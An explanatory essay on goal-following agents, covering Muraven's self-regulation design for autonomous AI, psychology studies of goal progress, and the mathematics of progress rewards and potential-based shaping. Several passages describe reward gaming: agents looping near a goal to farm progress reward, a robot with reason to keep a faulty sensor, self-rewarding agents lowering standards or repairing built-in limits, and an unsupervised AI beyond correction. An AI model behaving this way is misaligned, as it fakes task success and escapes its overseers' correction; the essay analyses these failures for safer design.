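# Goal-following agents and goal progress as motivation for an autonomous AI

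## What a goal-following agent is

A goal-following agent is a system that holds a goal and chooses actions by how far it expects them to advance that goal. The idea draws on control engineering and the psychology of human motivation. It matters in practice because developers now build AI systems that work for long stretches without a person giving the next instruction, and such a system needs something internal to rank its options and keep it working. The goal is an obvious candidate. If the agent can detect that it has reached the goal or moved closer to it, that signal might serve as its reward, so a person wouldn't have to supply one.

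For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel might stand in a corridor, five squares from a door. At each step it can move one square towards the door or away from it, or stay put. Its designers can reward it with either a single point when it arrives or a smaller amount for each square it moves closer. What the robot learns under each scheme depends on details such as the penalty for stepping backwards.

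### The basic terms

Molina (2020), in *What is an intelligent system?*, describes an agent as anything that can observe its environment and act to achieve its goals. The robot qualifies because it reads its position and moves. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says the degree depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and which actions it can take. If its wheels were locked, the robot could not achieve its goals even with a perfect map of the corridor.

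A goal is a state of the world that the agent is set to bring about or maintain, in this case the parcel being at the door. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. "If the door is ahead, move forward" is a policy that works well in this corridor. Some policies choose an action immediately, as a chess network does when it proposes a move without any search, while others compare several possible futures first.

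Reward is a number that scores what has just happened. In the simplest scheme, which *Subjective functions* (2025) adopts, the reward is 1 when the agent is in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training an agent by trial and error, adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Later reward counts for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and training pushes up the expected value of

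r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. With γ = 0.9, a point that will reach the robot in two steps is worth 0.81 of a point today.

A utility function gives each possible course of events a number for how good it is by the agent's standard. The robot's utility function might give 1 to every course of events in which the parcel gets to the door and 0 to all others. This utility can differ from the reward for arrival, though people often treat the two as the same. If the arrival sensor breaks and the robot delivers the parcel, the utility is 1 but the reward stays at 0.

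Much work in reinforcement learning assumes that a reward can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine the strong form of this assumption, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. They set out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold, without affirming or rejecting it outright. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) also points to theoretical work suggesting that rewards cannot capture some meaningful goals. A reward can express the goal of bringing a parcel to a door, so this goal is a fair test of whether a reward can motivate an agent at all.

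### Reaching a state and keeping it

The parcel at the door is an achievement goal: the agent brings the state about and is finished. A maintenance goal is a state that the agent has to keep, such as a charged battery or a room at 20 degrees. Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance and Achievement Goal Types*, sort two standard test problems this way. Getting through a maze is an achievement goal, and balancing a pole on a moving cart is a maintenance goal. For maintenance they propose a reward that depends on the distance d between the current state S and the desired state G:

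reward = σ if d(S, G) < ρ, and φ otherwise, with φ smaller than σ.

The agent receives the higher amount σ at every step where the state stays within the tolerance ρ. The formula doesn't specify a last step, and the task may never end.

Maintenance goals also differ in when the agent acts. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) calls a maintenance goal reactive if the agent restores the state after it lapses, like a robot that refuels once its tank falls below a threshold. A proactive goal requires the agent to prevent the lapse, which takes some foresight.

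An agent can be rewarded for attaining its goal or for making progress toward it. A reward for attainment stays at 0 for the robot's whole trip and jumps when it reaches the door. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of reward as extremely sparse and inefficient for training. A robot that never reaches the door gets no information about which of its moves were good. A common alternative is to measure progress by setting the reward to the negative of the agent's distance from the goal. The robot then gets a reward at every step, −5 at the start and −4 after one good move.

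Strictly, progress is the change in that reading, calculated as the distance before a move minus the distance after it. A step towards the door scores +1, a step away −1, and waiting 0. Rewarding progress encourages different behaviour from rewarding distance. A robot that parks one square short of the door gets −1 at every step under the distance reward and 0 under the progress reward. Progress also suits achievement goals better than maintenance goals. If the goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, a heating system that holds it there has no distance left to close, so it registers zero progress, the same as one that leaves the room stuck at 12.

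### Thermostats, trained habits and prompted models

A goal-following agent estimates what each action will bring about and uses that estimate to choose actions that serve its goal. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, the set temperature, and compares the room with it, but it has no expectations about what its own actions will do. It closes the switch whenever the room is cold, so if it were wired to a cooler by mistake, it would keep chilling a cold room.

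Outward behaviour does not always reveal the difference. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. The paper counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its choices by supposing that it optimises some utility function. In its example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse's score is how much better one can predict its turn by supposing that it is after the cheese than by tossing a coin, measured in log-probability. A mouse that goes for the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 (−0.50 against −0.69 for the coin). One that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that turns at random scores 0. A working thermostat also makes the right choice out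 of two every time, so it would presumably score the same as the perfect mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal states. One of their arguments is that the same behaviour fits goals at different levels of generality. A mouse that eats the cheese may have wanted this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The argument is strong for a trained network whose goals nobody wrote down, but weaker for an agent whose designer wrote in the goal and can read it back. Even then, the designer still has to show that the agent acts on that goal.

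An agent can also do well on a reward without representing any goal. If the corridor robot has trained only with the door at the east end, it can earn full reward by always going east. A robot that learned to do this would drive east into the wall if the door were moved to the west end, while a robot that takes the door's location as an input would turn round. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a policy tied to an expert's rewarded demonstrations and a goal-conditioned policy, which learns to reach whichever goal state it receives as an input. The goal-conditioned policy is likely to do better on goals it did not encounter in training.

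It is harder to say whether a language model given a goal in words is a goal-following agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text, one move at a time. The model made optimal moves 97 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 percent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. The team then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The resulting map was blurred, but it showed the model's position and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of the mistakes therefore look like those of a system heading for the goal with a poor map.

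So far the model resembles a goal-following agent. But the researchers also tested it with a key on the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that an association from training, between keys and making progress in games, competes with the goal in the prompt. A larger model might well ignore the key. Even so, the result shows that stating a goal does not guarantee that this goal alone determines what the model does. It is also not settled whether the decoded map drives the moves. When the team overwrote the model's internal activity with activity from an altered grid, its choices changed only if they overwrote every layer of the network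 at once.

### Three jobs for one signal

A signal based on reaching a goal or making progress toward it can train an agent by making the actions that led to the signal more likely in future. It can also help the agent choose between plans as it runs. A robot, for example, can compare going forward with going back by how much of the signal it expects from each. Finally, the signal can be what the agent wants. Here, an agent wants X rather than Y if it reliably pursues X when the two require different actions, whether or not it feels anything.

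Textbook theory tends to merge these jobs. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates reward as an update signal from reward as an optimisation target, and points out that standard reinforcement learning has one number serve as both. The updating is simple enough to write down. Let V(s) be the reward that an agent expects from situation s onwards. After it moves to situation s′ and receives reward r, a common learning rule computes the error

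δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

and adds it to V(s). A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. If it had expected nothing from the sound, and expects nothing more after the cheese, δ is 1 and the sound comes to predict cheese. The rule needs r as an input. It does not need the mouse to be after r.

Weighing plans is another separate process. An agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan before carrying it out and receiving any reward, so it relies on the expectations it has learned. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on the rewards that might produce safe agents, gives addictive drugs as an example of how these expectations can differ from the reward itself. Many people refuse a drug that their brain's reward system would score highly if they took it, because their learned judgement of the plan to take it is negative.

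A signal can train an agent without becoming the agent's goal. Suppose the corridor robot earns a point each time it reaches the door. Training strengthens whatever computations produced the runs that earned points. Since all of those runs ended at the door, a computation that responds to the door could have produced them as well as one that responds to points. If the robot's policy tracks the door, the robot will still drive there after we freeze the policy and unplug the point counter. Given a choice between the door without a point and a point without the door, it will choose the door.

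The choice adapts a test from the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which offers either pizza without reward or reward without pizza. The essay uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably takes the reward and leaves the task undone. It also claims that reinforcement learning will not in general produce such agents. The corridor cannot establish that claim, because the same training runs are consistent with a robot that wants the door, one that wants red objects and one that wants points, and the record of rewards doesn't show which of them the designers have got.

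The effect of a faulty progress signal depends on how the robot uses it. Suppose a fault in the robot's distance sensor makes one corner of the corridor look nearer to the door than it is. If the signal is used only to train the robot, the fault can leave it with a bad habit, which the designers may catch in testing. If the robot also uses the signal to evaluate its plans, the fault distorts every decision it makes near that corner. If the robot's goal is the reading itself, it would have a reason to keep the sensor broken.

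### The question

An agent's motivating signal is the quantity whose expected increase decides what the agent does. The question here is whether goal attainment or goal progress can be the whole motivating signal of an AI that works without supervision. Few would dispute that measuring either one is useful as part of the system, since denser rewards can speed up learning, but it is harder to defend the claim that such measures are enough when nobody is watching. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent, rewarded for hitting intermediate targets, that learns to circle its goal indefinitely without ever finishing, a failure that a supervisor would spot within minutes.

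It is also unclear where the goals come from. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that reward, in people, is the satisfaction of goals they have acquired. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like learning, which already needs a target, so the account seems to presuppose what it set out to explain. The designers of an artificial agent can stop this regress by installing the first goals themselves, but it may return if the agent has to choose its own. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) roughly follows the approach of installing goals. It proposes giving the agent a few built-in top-level goals, regular readings of its progress towards them, and the ability to reward itself for small steps when results are slow.

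## The design taken from human self-regulation

Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany who works on self-control, starts from the fact that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else. AI theorists often worry about a machine that does, such as a paperclip maker that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Because people also pursue goals, Muraven reasons that whatever keeps their goals in balance could do the same for a machine. His paper outlines the idea but includes no algorithm or experiment.

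### The loop and the hierarchy

The basic unit is a feedback loop with four parts. One monitors the current state and another the ideal state. A comparator measures the difference between the two, and an output function acts to reduce it. In the delivery robot, these would be the position reading, the stored location of the door, the count of squares left and the motors. Unlike a thermostat, Muraven's agent also needs some idea of which actions will reduce the difference. It learns this from experience and keeps checking, so it can change course when an action doesn't have the expected effect.

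Muraven expects autonomy to come from many such loops, arranged in a hierarchy and partly in conflict. In his example, a person texts someone they have met (a sub-goal) to make a friend (a goal), which serves a need to feel connected to others (a higher goal). Each level has its own loop, and the agent should be less willing to drop higher goals than lower ones. Someone whose friend doesn't answer the phone will easily give up the call but keep looking for company, first by trying another friend and then, if nobody answers, perhaps by posting on Facebook.

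The goals at the top are fixed. Muraven thinks that in people they evolved, and suggests that they include survival, social connection, competence, a meaningful impact on the world and a dislike of inconsistency. An AI doesn't need this exact list. Its designers would build in several general goals that serve human welfare and conflict with one another, partly to keep each one in check, and the agent would discover the lower goals by exploring.

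That saves a lot of specification, but the goals left at the top are the hardest to measure. A robot can count the squares to a door, but nobody has a comparable measure of human welfare. Muraven concedes that someone still has to work out how to state the top goals formally enough to assess progress on them.

To choose among lower goals, he suggests a rule from psychology that weighs how satisfying an outcome would be, how likely it is, how soon it would come, and whether it counts as a gain or a loss. The agent revises its priorities as it works. For example, a person who runs out of nails while building a shed moves "buy nails" up the list, but may paint the trim instead if the shop is closed. To revise its priorities this way, the agent must regularly assess its progress on each goal.

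### Why the agent rewards itself

Regular assessment is of little use when results are slow. Suppose an agent's goal is to raise a school's exam results, and the exams are six months away. Until then its comparator registers no change, however good its work is, and the agent may drop the goal for one that brings rewards sooner. Muraven proposes letting the agent reward itself for small actions that help it towards the goal, such as finishing a lesson plan.

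The exam results haven't changed, so the agent is rewarding itself based on a belief that lesson plans improve them rather than on measured progress. If the belief is wrong, it will keep collecting rewards until the exams show otherwise. Muraven offers some protection by having the agent judge abstract goals on several criteria. To tell whether it is having a positive effect on the world, it might look at other people's reactions, changes in its surroundings and how challenging the activity is. He would also loosen the criteria in unfamiliar situations and recalibrate them after a run of successes or failures.

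An agent that rewards itself could do so without making progress. Muraven therefore wants feedback that is hard to ignore, resistant to change and not easily replaced by other experiences. If the agent could ignore negative feedback, it would persist with a failing plan. If it could alter the feedback, it might lower the standard until any result passed. Drug users replace the feedback by getting the good feeling without the progress, which Muraven notes society generally frowns on. He doesn't explain how to build such protection into software, where tampering may be much easier than in a brain.

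### Progress against expectation

Muraven says that emotions supply the feedback in people. This part of the design is based on the work of the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier. The loop described above reduces the distance to the goal. Carver and Scheier add a second loop, which compares how quickly that distance is shrinking with a criterion, such as the rate the person expected. According to the summary of their theory in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), progress below the criterion feels bad and leads to more effort. Progress above it feels good and leads to less effort, which psychologists call "coasting". Coasting frees attention for other goals.

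In its simplest form the signal is

feeling = actual progress − expected progress.

Suppose the robot is in a long corridor and expects to cover 10 squares a minute. If it covers 12, the signal is +2, and if it covers 7, the signal is −3. If it covers exactly 10, the signal is 0 even though the robot is getting closer to the door, whereas a plain reward for progress would be 10. If the robot keeps resetting its expectation to its recent average, the positive and negative values will roughly cancel over time. The signal can help an agent decide where to put its effort, but it would be an odd thing to maximise, since the agent could raise it by expecting less.

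Muraven is also inconsistent about what good feelings do. He cites evidence that people give priority to goals they associate with positive feelings, but in Carver and Scheier's theory, doing well at a goal lowers its priority. An agent built on the first idea would put more and more into whatever was going well, while one built on the second would turn to something else. This difference matters a great deal for safety, which is a reason to look at what people actually do.

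### What the experiments found

There is fairly good evidence that people respond emotionally to their rate of progress. In *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) related satisfaction to both the level of an outcome and how fast it changes. Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) applied the idea to the pursuit of goals in *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect*.

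*Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences* (Beck, Scholer and Hughes, 2017) reports two experiments, with 62 and 134 participants, in which people did simulated office work to earn $5. Partway through, the researchers either took away some of a participant's progress or slowed further progress. They matched the two setbacks so that each reduced the chance of earning the money by the same amount. Both setbacks reduced enthusiasm and increased frustration, but the effects of the slowdown lasted longer. Since the chance of earning the money was the same, the feelings can't have depended on expected payment alone.

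The link between the speed of progress and how people feel has limits. In *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, Phan and Beck (2020) ran two experiments, with 147 and 179 people, using tasks that participants were practically certain to finish. Fast progress led participants to expect more time for the next task, but expecting more time predicted happiness only if they thought that task would be enjoyable, in one experiment, or well paid, in the other. Quick progress on a routine job may therefore feel good mostly because of what comes after it. A questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, found that the rate of change matters more to satisfaction when people think of the outcome as a change than when they think of its overall level.

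The evidence on effort is more mixed. Fulford and colleagues asked 24 people, half of them with bipolar disorder in remission, to choose three goals each, such as spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day for 21 days, participants rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected by the next report, all on scales from 0 to 4. On average, effort in the next period fell by about a third of a point when progress exceeded expectations by one point, and rose by a quarter of a point when progress fell short by one point.

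These results fit the theory, but they have another possible explanation. The researchers calculated the change in effort by subtracting effort during the period of progress from effort afterward. Someone who works unusually hard one morning will probably make more progress than expected and then return to their normal effort in the afternoon. That would look like coasting even if feelings about progress played no part. The study also didn't measure those feelings. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver, in *On the mechanics of goal striving*, fill part of this gap with experiments in which positive feedback produced good feelings, and those feelings helped cause people to ease off and shift to another goal.

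Other studies suggest the opposite. In the second experiment by Beck and colleagues, enthusiastic participants put in more effort and performed better, while frustrated ones performed worse. *Motivational and emotional determinants of health goal progress in inflammatory bowel disease* followed patients pursuing personal health goals. Those with more positive emotions at one assessment reported more progress at the next, which the paper interprets as an upward cycle.

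*Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2007) may explain some of the conflict. In a diary study and two experiments, the same emotion could have opposite effects on effort depending on how close the person was to the goal. Near the goal, good feelings led people to ease off and turn to something else. If this is right, a designer who wants to copy human behaviour has to make effort depend on the remaining distance as well as the pace of progress.

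The designer would also have to decide how strongly the agent eases off, since people differ. In Fulford and colleagues' study, a one-point surplus of progress reduced effort by half a point among participants without a mood disorder and by a fifth of a point among those with bipolar disorder. The researchers suggest that easing off less could let an early success build into mania, but they couldn't test this because the study included no manic episodes.

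### Goals that act as rewards

Muraven's design also needs an agent to be motivated by goals that have no built-in payoff, as people evidently are. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a review of goals in reinforcement learning, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that goals largely determine what counts as a reward, and redefine reward as a signal of how well an agent is performing relative to its current goal. For example, marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the time they had set out to achieve.

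The review extends this even to food. In one theory it covers, food is rewarding because it brings the body closer to the state it needs to maintain, so a burger is worth little to someone who has just had a large meal. The reward in this theory is for progress toward a maintenance goal.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated goals from reward by asking people to pick either the best or the worst option from a set. In most decision experiments, the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task, but when the task is to find the worst option, the least rewarding one fits. Across three behavioural studies and a brain-imaging study, fit with the goal dominated reward value in explaining both choices and brain activity. They also found separate signals of expected reward, so adopting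 a goal doesn't seem to switch off a person's other valuations.

Goals can give value to things that had none. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) found that people can learn from unfamiliar images that stand in for rewards, and that these images produce reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits.

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, compared how well people learn from points and from images they have been told are goals. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the screen had just labelled as the goal, while a wrong answer produced a different image. The 54 participants in the first experiment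 learned better with points, even when they had only one goal image to remember, and learning from goal images got worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four. Participants recognised the goal images about as reliably as points, so simple confusion about the images can't explain the gap.

In the second experiment, with 51 participants, people learned better when a simple rule identified the goal images (for instance, all were filled shapes) than when they had to memorise combinations of features. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold a goal in working memory, which somewhat impairs learning, and later condense it into a rule they can apply automatically.

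Attaining an arbitrary goal seems to be able to act as a reward in people, at least in undergraduates doing short tasks on instruction. The images in these tasks could instead be just information, since a participant can learn from "that was the right key" without valuing the image. But the dopamine signals count against this reading, as does another of the 2026 experiments, in which goal images stayed the same throughout and participants gradually came to prefer them to the others. How the brain turns reaching a goal into a reward signal is still an open question, as the 2023 review acknowledges.

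Progress is only part of human motivation. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), a computational account, distinguishes selecting a goal from pursuing it. People weigh benefits and drawbacks carefully while selecting a goal, and progress dominates only once they have committed to one. On this account, progress would explain why people keep pursuing a goal but not why they chose it.

### From people to machines

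To argue from people to machines, Muraven has to assume that human self-regulation works well, that engineers can copy it, and that its safety doesn't depend on human weakness.

Muraven states the first assumption strongly, writing that evolution and upbringing have shaped people for optimal goal pursuit, although he accepts that they sometimes fall short. People fall short quite often. They keep few of the many New Year's resolutions they make, and they persist with goals that have stopped being worthwhile. In experiments that the 2023 review describes, participants moving towards one of two targets usually stuck with it even after a disruption had left them closer to the other. Wanting an outcome can also distort perception. Participants who stood to earn a bonus if an ambiguous image turned out to be mostly a face were more likely to see a face, even though they were also paid for accuracy.

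Muraven could reply that he needs human self-regulation to be safe more than he needs it to be efficient, since a person who abandons a resolution does little harm. But his case for safety treats the worst examples as malfunctions. He classes people who pursue a goal beyond reason as mentally ill, and takes their treatment as a sign that self-regulation has failed and that the goals themselves are sound. Almost any design looks safe if its worst outcomes are treated as malfunctions. A designer needs to know how often these malfunctions happen, and Muraven gives no figures.

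The second assumption is more plausible, as long as copying means reproducing what the system does and not how the brain does it. Engineers have long built feedback loops, and giving an artificial agent a reward for reaching an arbitrary state takes one line of code. Knowing what to copy is harder, because psychologists don't agree on when good progress should increase effort and when it should reduce it. Laboratory measures don't help much either. In *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict*, neither brain responses nor behaviour on a laboratory task was related to people's progress on everyday goals, although a measure of self-control as a personality trait was.

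The theory also doesn't adequately explain where goals come from. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura, replying to Carver and Scheier, complain that goals enter the theory as a deus ex machina. Muraven's agent has to find all its lower goals itself, and the theory of feedback loops is little help in predicting which ones it will find.

The assumption about weakness is the hardest to defend, because Muraven himself relies on weakness. He argues that people stop pursuing even pleasant goals partly because their self-control gives out, and he regards this failure as a useful limit. A machine doesn't tire like this unless someone designs it to, and an agent able to modify itself might treat the fatigue as a fault to repair. People also have limited strength and need other people's cooperation, and family, doctors or the police can often step in when someone's goals go badly wrong. Muraven remarks that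 evolution and society have tested human goals as successful, but they tested those goals in creatures with these limits, which is weak evidence about the same goals in an agent without them.

One of Muraven's own examples, a dictator who jails his opponents, illustrates the problem. The dictator, Muraven writes, may convince himself that he is doing it for the good of society. Muraven mentions the case as an exception and holds that self-regulation has checks against such self-deception. But the dictator may have the same basic goals and feedback loops as anyone else. He differs in having no one in a position to correct him, and a capable AI working without supervision could be in the same situation.

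## The mathematics of rewarding progress

Muraven wants his agent to assess its progress regularly and reward itself for small steps, but he gives no formula for the reward. The choice of formula matters a great deal. Let d be the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it. An agent could receive

- the plain difference, d − d′
- gains only, max(0, d − d′), which pays for getting closer and charges nothing for falling back
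- the discounted difference, d − γd′, which researchers call potential-based shaping.

All of these give the delivery robot a reward for a step towards the door. The table shows the discounted total reward each one gives for four ways of behaving. The robot starts five squares from the door, γ is 0.9, and the episode (one run of the task) ends if the robot reaches the door.

| What the robot does | Plain difference | Gains only | Potential-based shaping |
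|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the door | 4.10 | 4.10 | 5 |
| Walks to one square short and parks | 3.44 | 3.44 | 5 |
| Walks to one square short, then steps back and forth forever | 3.09 | 6.55 | 5 |
| Stands still at the start | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The robot earns the most reward by delivering the parcel under the plain difference, but by never delivering it under gains only. Shaping gives it no reason to prefer one course of action over another.

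### The plain difference

A straight walk closes one square at each of five steps, so the robot collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.10.

To see what this reward favours in general, write d₀ for the starting distance, d₁ for the distance after one step, and so on. The total is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Each later distance appears twice. For example, d₁ appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of +γ. Collecting the terms gives

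total = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

This also holds for a robot that never arrives, as long as its distance from the door can't grow without limit. Since the robot can't change d₀, it maximises its total by minimising the discounted sum of its later distances. On the straight walk those distances are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their discounted sum is 9.05. Subtracting a tenth of that from 5 gives 4.10 again. The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the total is the starting distance minus a weighted average of all later distances, in which the earliest count most.

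A reward for progress is therefore closer to a reward for being near the goal than it looks. The two score single steps differently, but they rank all policies in the same order by total discounted reward, because the progress total equals d₀ plus (1 − γ) times the nearness total.

No behaviour in the corridor beats walking straight to the door. The robot can get at most one square closer to the door per step, so the direct route keeps its distance as small as possible at every moment. The same argument applies to any building where moves always succeed and d is the number of steps along the shortest open route.

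It can fail if d is the straight-line distance. Suppose a glass wall stands one square short of the door, and the only way round starts with three steps in the wrong direction, followed by eight steps that each bring the robot one square closer. Walking up to the glass and staying there earns 3.44. The detour earns only 1.44, even though it is the only way to deliver the parcel, because discounting reduces the later gains more than the early losses. The robot would need a discount factor of about 0.975 or higher for the detour to earn more.

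With γ = 1, the weighted sum disappears, and the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. The detour then earns 5, and the route to the glass wall earns 4. But a robot that wanders the building for a thousand steps before delivering the parcel also earns 5. Without discounting, neither the time taken nor anything else that happens on the way affects the total, so the robot has no incentive to hurry.

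### Paying for gains only

A designer might prefer to reward success without punishing setbacks. This seems harmless, since the robot gets no reward for moving away from the door.

The robot earns 3.44 by walking to within one square of the door. One more step would add 0.656 and end the episode. If it steps back instead, it loses nothing, and it can then collect a full point for stepping forward again. Repeating this forever adds

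γ⁵ + γ⁷ + γ⁹ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ²) = 3.11,

for a total of 6.55. Hovering beats arriving whenever γ⁵ / (1 − γ²) is greater than γ⁴, which simplifies to γ² + γ > 1. That is true for every γ above about 0.618. Designers normally use values much closer to 1, because a robot with γ = 0.6 would barely value anything ten steps away.

A large enough bonus for arriving can fix the problem. The bonus must exceed 3.74 points at γ = 0.9 and about 49 points at γ = 0.99. The more the robot values future rewards, the larger the bonus must be, and the required bonus grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

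The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

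A set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of an agent that can gain reward by stepping back and forth. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward therefore yields 2 and a step back yields −1, for a net gain of 1 per pair. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total reward by making one more pair of steps before going to the goal.

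Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the general rule. On any route that returns to its starting point, the gains and losses of distance cancel, so a gains-only bonus adds up to half the total size of all the changes. This is positive for every loop on which the distance changes. They also tested the bonus in two small navigation tasks. None of the 20 agents they trained with it learned either task, and in almost every test episode the trained agents went round in loops. When they used the same distance measure in potential-based shaping, 17 of 20 agents learned.

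### Making every loop worthless

A designer can rule out such loops by making sure that no closed loop earns anything. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the idea that, without discounting, the added rewards around any loop should sum to zero. The plain difference meets this condition, but with discounting a loop still earns a little, because a step forward earns 1 now and the step back a moment later loses only 0.9.

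Potential-based shaping deals with discounting by putting the factor γ inside the reward. The total is

(d₀ − γd₁) + γ(d₁ − γd₂) + γ²(d₂ − γd₃) + …

Here −γd₁ cancels +γd₁, −γ²d₂ cancels +γ²d₂, and so on, so after T steps only d₀ − γᵀd_T remains. If the robot has arrived, d_T is 0. If it never arrives, γᵀd_T still shrinks towards 0 as T grows, because γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the corridor limits how large d_T can be. Either way the total is d₀, which is 5.

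The individual rewards still differ. On the straight walk, the robot receives 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which add up to 5 after discounting. If it stays at the start forever, it receives 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 at every step, and the discounted total is also 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

The shaped reward splits into two parts:

d − γd′ = (d − d′) + (1 − γ)d′.

The first part is plain progress. The second is a bonus that the robot receives at every step, equal to a tenth of the remaining distance. This bonus exactly cancels the weighted average of later distances that plain progress subtracts. Equivalently, plain progress is a neutral shaping reward minus a penalty for every moment spent away from the goal. All of the motivation comes from the penalty, so approaching the door benefits the robot only because it shortens the time the robot spends far from the door.

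### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this neutrality holds far beyond corridors. Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward R and a discount factor γ. The designer picks a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. For the robot, Φ = −d. The designer then adds to R the shaping reward

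F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone.

F must use the same γ as the agent's own objective. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires a final state that the agent can't leave, that gives no further reward, and that every policy reaches with certainty. The corridor robot would violate the last condition because it can stand still forever.

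The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected discounted reward available to an agent that takes action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

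This is the same equation with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So Q − Φ gives the best achievable values under the shaped reward. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the ranking of the actions in each state unchanged.

As Klassen notes, the same shift applies to every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one. In the terms of the course notes *Reward Shaping*, shaping doesn't change an action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than following the policy.

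Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any other kind of reward for moving between states will make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Other rewards can still work in some environments. The plain difference works well in the open corridor but fails at the glass wall, so a designer who doesn't know which building the robot will work in can't rely on it. Knowing the task gives the designer more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

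### Guidance without a motive

Under the theorem, shaping leaves the agent's original objective intact, which is a problem for anyone who wants progress to be the motive. Suppose the robot also gets 1 point on arrival. Without shaping, walking straight to the door earns 0.66 and standing still earns 0. With shaping, these become 5.66 and 5, so the difference is still 0.66. If the designer removes the point for arrival, the difference is 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer walking to the door over standing still. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to finish in the goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create one.

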